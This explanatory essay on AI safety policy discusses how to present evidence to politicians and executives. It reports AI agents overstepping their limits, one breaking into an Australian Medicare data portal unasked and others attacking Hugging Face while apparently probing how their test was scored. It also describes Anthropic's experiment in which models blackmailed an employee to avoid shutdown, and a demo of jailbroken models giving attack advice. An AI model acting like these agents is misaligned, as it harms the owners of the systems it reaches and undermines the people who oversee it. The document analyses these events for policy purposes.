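On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they endorsed for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

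- Internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- A team inside the company that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
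- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The measures are sensible. A board committee in direct contact with the safety team might have heard about the message board that OpenAI's leaders missed. But Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already followed several of the practices, and that such guardrails do not always work.

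The accord creates no legal duties, so no official can use it to delay a release or fine a company that skips an audit. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The company appoints its own auditor, and the findings go to its board, so a government may never see them. American law forbids deceptive commercial claims, so a regulator could perhaps pursue a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it, but probably only after the deception came to light.

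The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A legislator who hears only Sacks's description may conclude that the problem no longer needs a law.

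### What governments learn from companies

An incident in Australia shows how long a government can be unaware of an AI accident in its own systems. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurer, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

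OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an agency's public inbox for reporting security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw, and the news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

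The prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded it, at least 29 before the company told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the government. A law with a reporting deadline would shorten only the second of these delays. Recording breaches sooner would require companies to watch their agents more closely, and passing the news on faster within a government would require somebody on duty who knows whom to call.

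Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and announced an inquiry that would also examine why Australia's own security agencies had missed the intrusion.

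The damage was slight. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal information. Ministers were more troubled by how the agent had behaved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence and said he was concerned that the agent had climbed it without being asked.

The breach also seems to have changed policy. In December 2025, Australia's National AI Plan had dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory guardrails. After the breach, the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that the incident gave it more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. This suggests that the government had discounted the risk partly because it lacked information, though one case isn't enough to tell how much that mattered.

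The United States also depends on companies. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the replacement he signed on 2 June 2026, a voluntary review of frontier models before release. A company with something to hide can decline it. Reviews before release may also miss internal systems like the agent in Australia, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

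California requires more under a 2025 law, which makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law counts loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, so a breach like Australia's would probably not qualify. Governments need to hear about near misses to correct their estimates of the risk before anyone gets hurt.

### Elections, attention and lobbying

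A law that prevents an accident costs money now, and if it works, voters see nothing happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 study of American presidential elections by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. Floods and storms return often enough for voters to learn from them, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a politician can probably expect even less credit for preventing one.

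Legislators have little time to study AI. Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years and vote on everything from farm subsidies to war. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists had advised it on science and technology.

The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works largely as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give research, draft text and advice to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can get more done. If Hall and Deardorff are right, an industry can change what a legislature works on without changing anyone's mind about the danger. For a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, as a way AI companies shape policy.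 This is evidence of what insiders believe, but nobody has measured how many bills agenda-setting has changed.

Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state-by-state AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. On the other side, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

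This split makes it hard to tell why companies ask for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The companies may want relief from competitive pressure or protection from smaller rivals, and a legislator can tell which by asking what a proposed rule would cost the company that supports it.

### How politicians read evidence

Better information helps only if politicians read it accurately. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues tested this on Danish city councillors, who run schools, childcare and care for the elderly. They invited all 2,445 councillors, and 954 took part. They also ran the experiments on 1,006 members of the public.

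Researchers first asked participants whether they preferred public or private provision of services, a question Danish parties have fought over for decades. They then presented invented figures on the performance of two suppliers and asked which had done better. The question took some working out but had only one right answer. Some participants saw suppliers called A and B, while others saw the same kind of figures with one supplier labelled public and the other private. Comparing these groups separates political bias from difficulty with arithmetic. When the labels were visible, councillors tended to misread figures that contradicted their politics.

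In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied how much evidence people received while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. The councillors' prior attitudes mattered more as the evidence grew, and the public showed a largely similar pattern. The researchers had expected that more evidence, all pointing the same way, would be harder to explain away.

Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a common remedy for motivated reasoning: making people justify their judgements. They gave 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public figures on two providers of care for the elderly, one with 83.0% of its clients satisfied and the other with 74.7%. Having to justify their answer made members of the public rely less on their politics, but made councillors rely on it more. In a second experiment, with 718 councillors and 1,063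 members of the public, both groups put more effort into finding and processing information when they had to justify themselves. The councillors may therefore have used the extra effort to defend a view they already held. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians suffer more than voters do for appearing inconsistent.

The two papers are not fully independent, because overlapping research teams tested councillors for both in late 2014, and much of the data on politicians appears to come from one survey. The councillors were mostly part-time local politicians answering questions about invented data, with nothing at stake.

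How far the results apply to AI depends on how settled politicians' views are. Most legislators have never campaigned on AI accidents, and someone without a firm position has less to defend. This advantage may not last in the United States. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic about AI and listed it as a hoax alongside climate change and the Russia investigation. Once voters treat an opinion about AI as a sign of party loyalty, the Danish results become more relevant. Evidence about AI accidents is also more ambiguous than a table with one right answer, so readers can more easily reach the conclusion they want.

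Evidence may still influence politicians despite these two results. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, who co-wrote the first paper, say they expect evidence to shift politicians' attitudes eventually, as it has on climate change. Christensen and Moynihan cite a study in which American state legislators received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Those legislators were less likely to get a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. Holding politicians accountable for accuracy may work better than asking them to defend an opinion.

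### Acting early or waiting for proof

A government that regulates early may choose a rule that does not work, while one that waits for proof may act only after the harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It is severe for AI because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A legislature is considering compulsory tests for AI agents on electricity grids, at a cost of 100 million dollars a year. There is a 10% chance that untested agents are dangerous, in which case they would do 5 billion dollars of damage a year. In two years everyone will know whether they are. Over 20 years, the expected costs are:

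| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | 2 billion dollars |
| Wait two years, then pass a rule only if the agents are dangerous | 1.18 billion dollars |
| Pass a rule now that expires after two years unless renewed | 0.38 billion dollars |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule here, because the rule would probably be a waste. If the yearly damage were 10 billion dollars, the permanent rule would be better than waiting. A temporary rule is the best choice in both cases, provided that the legislature learns whether the rule is useful and lets it expire if it isn't. Compulsory tests can supply that knowledge, while a rule that only banned the agents would leave everyone knowing no more in two years than they do now. Finding out two years late doesn't help if the catastrophe is irreversible.

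Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of what AI does. They say governments can develop that understanding faster by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to be more open, monitoring harms and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Policymakers who skip this work may waste money and political goodwill on the wrong danger.

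Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned a few months earlier, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demanding proof can also be a way to delay action. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research while the harm continued. Casper and his colleagues add that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and familiar harms are easier to measure than unprecedented ones.

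The tobacco comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives publicly say that theirs is. But a company can warn about extinction in general terms and still demand proof before it accepts a particular rule.

The two papers disagree less about what to do than their titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, mostly ways to produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues would support much of this. The two groups still disagree about what a government should do about a severe danger while the evidence is limited. It is useful to ask a minister who wants to wait what evidence would be enough and who is collecting it, because the minister is unlikely to know more next year if nobody is.

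### When a government has good reasons to go ahead

A state may judge the risk correctly and still consider falling behind worse. Suppose a minister believes that moving fast raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but cuts the chance that a hostile state will dominate the world by 10 points. Moving fast is then the better choice if domination would be more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. Many reasonable people would say it is that bad.

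One way to change this minister's mind is to question the 10 points. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States has no guarantee of winning a race, and that a race could itself start a war. If the rival speeds up in response, as it does in most models of races between states, the 10 points may shrink to almost nothing while the added danger remains. The minister has also counted the catastrophe as one country's loss, when much of the harm would fall on countries that had no say.

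Smaller states have another reason to be cautious about regulating AI. Britain cannot slow American or Chinese companies down, and a strict British law might drive some developers away without making an accident much less likely. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Seeking international agreement first is defensible for a country that cannot act effectively alone, but it also lets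 a government express alarm for years without passing a law. A good test of whether the government intends to legislate would be whether officials are drafting a bill in the meantime.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but its commitments are weaker than those Burnham wants. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without common limits on risk. They also set no deadlines, so a company could take as long to send an alert as OpenAI took to tell Australia and still keep its promise.

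## Choosing evidence that decision-makers find credible

A minister or chief executive who dislikes a conclusion will look for the weakest point in the evidence for it, so a briefer should find that point first.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | A sceptic's first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | That a failure happens outside the laboratory | How often it happens, or that a larger one is coming | Was that AI in general, or one careless company? |
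| Live demonstration | That a system can do something today | What the system does when nobody is steering it | Did you set this up? |
| Laboratory experiment | What changes a system's behaviour, if there is a proper comparison | How often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use | Would it do this if you had not cornered it? |
| Expert testimony | What informed people believe, and why | That they are right | What do they gain if I believe them? |
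| Forecast | How likely people think an event is, in a form others can check later | How to prevent it | How good is their record? |
| Theoretical argument | Why a failure could happen before it ever has | How likely it is | Which assumption would I have to reject? |

Theoretical arguments are the easiest kind of evidence to dismiss, but they are necessary because the worst accidents have never happened. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises much of the research on deceptive AI but accepts that there are good reasons to expect the problem. Developers often train systems on goals that only roughly match what they want. The training data is full of human schemes that a model could copy. Agents also set themselves intermediate steps that nobody asked for, such as downloading software. These are reasons to check for deception, but a minister can't use them to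 estimate how likely it is. A forecast does give a probability, but it is of little use to someone who thinks the event is science fiction.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Briefers like to quote warnings from the heads of AI companies, because people seldom warn the public about their own product. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried such quotes on American voters. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they react to each line.

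The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect", in which catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed possible.

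This is weak evidence for a general rule. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. It did not randomly assign people to scripts, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. The firm wanted a message that would build support for safety rules, and it names no client, so readers cannot tell who paid for the work. The participants were also voters, and a minister's adviser who has already read about the attack is unlikely to be horrified by it.

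In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If legislators are similar, someone who wants a reporting law may not need to convince them that AI could cause a catastrophe, and might lose their support by trying.

It is also unclear whether conservatives disliked the argument or the men making it. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans to rate quotations with the names removed. Among voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with a passage by Altman about the scientific progress AI will bring. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation was more divisive, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The most popular quotation was from Pope Leo XIV, with 60% agreeing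 that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. So content matters even when readers don't know the source. But Altman's passage praised AI rather than warning about it, and nobody rated the same words with his name attached, so a briefer can't tell from these results how much his name would change the response. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, had also publicly opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

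Some well-informed people discount executives' warnings as self-serving. Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, a page from a business newsletter, dismisses Amodei's proposal to slow AI as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". A briefer cannot settle what Amodei's motives are, so it is safer to quote executives' specific, embarrassing admissions that can be checked. OpenAI's admission that it had monitoring software but did not run it on the July tests is better evidence than its leaders' general remarks about extinction.

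Someone who resigns to give a warning also makes a personal sacrifice. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites unnamed sources who told the news site Semafor that Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic was the main motivation for a bipartisan safety bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating in September. Coxon had given up a job to make his warning, though it did not rest on better data than the executives' warnings.

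The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for colleagues of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is by far the most famous of the three, but Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and could answer questions about what the agents did. A sceptical senator would find those answers harder to dismiss than an opinion about the future. Witnesses also cannot choose what legislators ask. According to Representative Min's office, members at one House roundtable raised pornographic deepfakes, AI's energy use and the possibility that an AI system would block a military strike on moral grounds.

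### Demonstrations to legislators

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried out AI models without their usual safeguards at a closed session hosted by the House Homeland Security Committee. NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that ran the session, reports that its students and members of Congress asked the models about attacks and explosives and got detailed answers (NCITE, 2026). Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters that in less than three seconds it suggested ways to find a member and the best places to carry out the kidnapping.

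NCITE had also asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the altered one gave step-by-step instructions, according to *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026). This comparison is more informative than Garbarino's question because it shows what the safeguards prevented. It does not show whether the plan would have worked, or whether an attacker could have found the same advice with a search engine.

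The session was about misuse, because somebody had deliberately disabled the safeguards and a person had asked for every harmful answer. A briefer who cited it as evidence about accidents would be wrong, and anyone who attended might notice.

Legislators who see how powerful a system is may also want to have it, which a safety advocate would not expect. In May, Anthropic's executives showed the same committee how their Mythos model finds flaws in software. Anthropic had held the model back from full public release because it could be misused. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) quotes a committee aide who left convinced that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models, and who wanted to protect the country's lead over China. A second person said that members had also discussed safeguards. The aide's conclusion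 is reasonable, since defenders can use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

Whoever gives a demonstration also has a lot of control over what gets discussed. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Altman visited Congress to preview a new model. When a reporter asked whether the attack had come up in his meetings, he answered "not really", according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

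To demonstrate an accident, the presenter has to give the system an ordinary task and let it go wrong by itself, which may not happen during the demonstration. If an agent oversteps in 5% of runs, an audience that watches ten runs has only a 40% chance of seeing it happen. A recording solves this, but the presenter should explain that the agent oversteps in only one run in 20. Otherwise the audience will assume that it always behaves like that.

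### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to a fictional employee's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the result led to headlines about AI blackmail and a mention in Congress. Most of the coverage did not make clear that the researchers had been trying to produce blackmail.

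Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that if a model emailed the chief executive instead of taking the harmful action, the researchers added a line to its instructions saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept closing off options until the harmful one was the model's best remaining way to reach its goal. Lynch wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. He added that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

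Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute object that such a contrived test is weak evidence of what models tend to do. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

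Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in many of the AI studies. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often have no comparison group, do not clearly define what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. One remedy is to compare a test in which a model is told to shut itself down with one that gives it equally contradictory instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model is as inconsistent about the dessert as about the shutdown order, the shutdown test is poor evidence that it resists being shut down.

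Stories about AI also become exaggerated as people retell them. Many people have heard that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a human researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. A minister who repeats the popular version in public and is then corrected will trust the next briefing less.

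Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that Anthropic had always made clear that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Stress tests can find a failure before it hurts anyone. If a developer promises that its model would never harm a user to protect itself, one counterexample disproves the promise, even if the setting is contrived. But a claim about how often models do this needs realistic conditions and a comparison group. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the study, agrees that AI researchers need better training in designing experiments, but thinks the technology changes so quickly that they will also need faster, rougher tests. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne finds the critics' recommendations hard to argue against and suspects that the dispute is partly about how many studies deserve the criticism.

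The events of 2026 showed that both sides were partly right. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, so Anthropic's researchers were right to worry about AI systems choosing harmful means to reach a goal. But the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and nobody had threatened to replace them. A board that had prepared only for AI systems protecting themselves would have been watching for the wrong motive.

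Exaggerating a laboratory result also helps people who want to dismiss the danger. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the British paper as proof that these tests use a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines". But Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better research because they took the risks seriously.

"AI will blackmail people to avoid being shut down" is therefore a bad summary of the experiment. An honest one is longer:

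In 2025, Anthropic's researchers designed a fictional situation to leave an AI model only harmful ways to avoid being shut down. Some models threatened to reveal a man's affair. These models were capable of making such a threat, but the test did not measure how likely they are to do so in ordinary use.

This version does not claim that the models wanted to survive, but leaving that out probably doesn't make it much less persuasive. In an experiment with 815 people, Hou, Hao and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on readers' views (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). However, the passages they compared were neutral explanations, not accounts of misbehaviour.

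Before quoting a rate from any such test, a briefer should ask whether a person read the transcripts. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which one automated detector reported dramatic scheming that had not happened, while another missed a model's open response to a harmful situation. The researchers found both errors only when they read the transcripts.

### Whether warning shots change policy

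People who worry about AI disagree about whether a limited accident would frighten governments into acting or whether governments would explain it away. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written the week after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became public, took the gloomier view that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

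The political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory between these two in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that solutions often exist before the problem they end up solving, and that a crisis briefly gives their supporters a chance to get them passed. American drug law is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, largely over their prices. His bill was in trouble when Americans learned in July 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. Within three months, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, even though the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

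People also used the attack on Hugging Face to promote very different policies. Within days, House members from both parties unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Leading AI companies would have to build the "kill switch" themselves (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Hugging Face's chief executive wanted compulsory public reporting of such attacks but did not endorse the bill (The New York Sun, *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*). Representative Jay Obernolte used the attack to argue for more money for the federal body that tests frontier models, according to MLex.

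In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the company's decisions reckless and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). At least one prominent conservative therefore found such warnings useful when he could cite them alongside a real incident.

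Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. In a letter that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August, the signatories supported action on the risks from misaligned models, but they too feared that unpredictable restrictions on American models would make Chinese ones look more attractive.

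Binding rules have been much rarer than hearings. LaCasse reports that California enacted two laws, one to designate independent organisations that assess frontier models and the other to register AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the attack may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. The White House accord of September was voluntary, and in November Trump still opposed strict regulation. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system, moved further towards its own law. Governments may take an incident more seriously when they are the victim, though one case is weak evidence for this.

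It is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused, because the staff letter on pacing AI, Coxon's resignation, the chief executives' call for a slowdown and a congressional election campaign all came within the same few months. The record so far fits Kingdon's theory better than either of the simpler predictions. The attack drew attention quickly, and people used it to promote policies that many of them probably already favoured. Anyone who hopes the next incident will change the law should have a draft ready before it happens.

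### Choosing for a minister and a chief executive

Suppose a briefer wants to claim that the electricity-grid agent made by Merrow, the invented company, could cause serious harm during an ordinary task without anyone telling it to. The briefer has three pieces of evidence for this claim. The first is the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal while researching medical spending. The second is Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The third is Merrow's own test record, in which the agent tried to cut power to a hospital in 20 of 1,000 runs and a human operator stopped it every time.

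A briefer meeting an energy minister should start with the Medicare incident. It happened to a government, nobody had told the agent to break in, and the minister's staff can check the account against documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The briefer should volunteer that the damage was slight. When the minister objects that a data portal is not an electricity grid, the briefer can describe Merrow's 20 runs. An outside briefer may not have the record of those runs, in which case the most useful result of the meeting would be for the minister to ask Merrow for it.

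Merrow's chief executive could easily dismiss the Medicare breach as the fault of another company's agent, which had different safeguards, so the briefer should start with the 20 runs. If the chief executive replies that operators caught every one, the briefer can point out that a million runs would produce roughly 20,000 attempts at the same rate, and that 20 catches are not enough evidence that operators would stop them all.

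The blackmail experiment is a poor opening for either meeting because the briefer would spend most of the time defending Anthropic's setup. It is useful if the chief executive insists that a well-trained model would never choose to hurt anyone.

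## Explaining the danger to different audiences

Even with good evidence, a briefer has to decide which harm to name, how to describe its cause and how alarming to sound. Most experiments on these choices involved members of the public, so they are only a rough guide to what will convince a chief executive or a minister. The studies also seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measured different things.

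### Which harm to name

Critics say that talk about extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ only in subject.

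Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower ratings for present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe expected present harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Its participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

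So a briefer can mention catastrophe without making the public forget about present harms. The experiments did not test whether governments get distracted, and a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two dangers. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

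Messages about extinction did badly in a survey of what would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last, although existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

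The test compared the messages with each other and didn't measure how persuasive each was on its own, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people. It also didn't require anyone to sign anything. Each theme had three messages, so one badly worded message could lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Focus groups also cast doubt on the winner, because people who cared about jobs rarely connected them to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and wanted a message that would mobilise people.

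The jobs message may also fail to build support for rules that prevent accidents. A voter who writes to a representative about jobs probably wants help for workers, which will not stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to build demand for wider rules on AI, but they did not check this in their message test.

Engagious recommends connecting the subjects in a fixed order. Its script moved from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to the Hugging Face attack, then to possible catastrophes, and finally to specific remedies. Conservatives in its focus groups were more receptive to those remedies than to the idea of "more regulation."

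*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises earlier surveys in which executives, academics and policymakers worried most about misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity. An AI agent that breaks into computers is already a cybersecurity problem, so a briefer can start with cybersecurity when talking to an official who has never thought about extinction.

One experiment did involve real legislators. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social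 impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on a fact sheet or story, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

Stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. Legislators also responded equally to ethical and economic arguments. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more. But the emails went out in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and a click shows interest, not necessarily support for a law. A legislator's office may open a story as readily as a fact sheet, so a briefer can send both.

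### Fear, hope and a remedy

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) summarises Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, an experiment on tone with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article emphasised the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the last moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was a control.

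The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the article less credible, which weakened its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that hope is the best way to win support for a law. People who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. The hopeful article seems to have done well partly because readers found it credible and came away thinking that regulation would work. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

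Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and therefore asks readers to treat the results with caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the writing could explain the differences. Still, the findings suggest that a briefer who describes a danger should also describe a remedy and explain why it would work. Hope about a remedy is different from hope about AI in general. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against safety rules, and its participants did not believe many of the promised improvements in health, food and the economy.

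### What an argument does to people's estimates

The Harvard event in March 2026 shows how people may respond to an hour of argument. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after survey answers of 89 of them.

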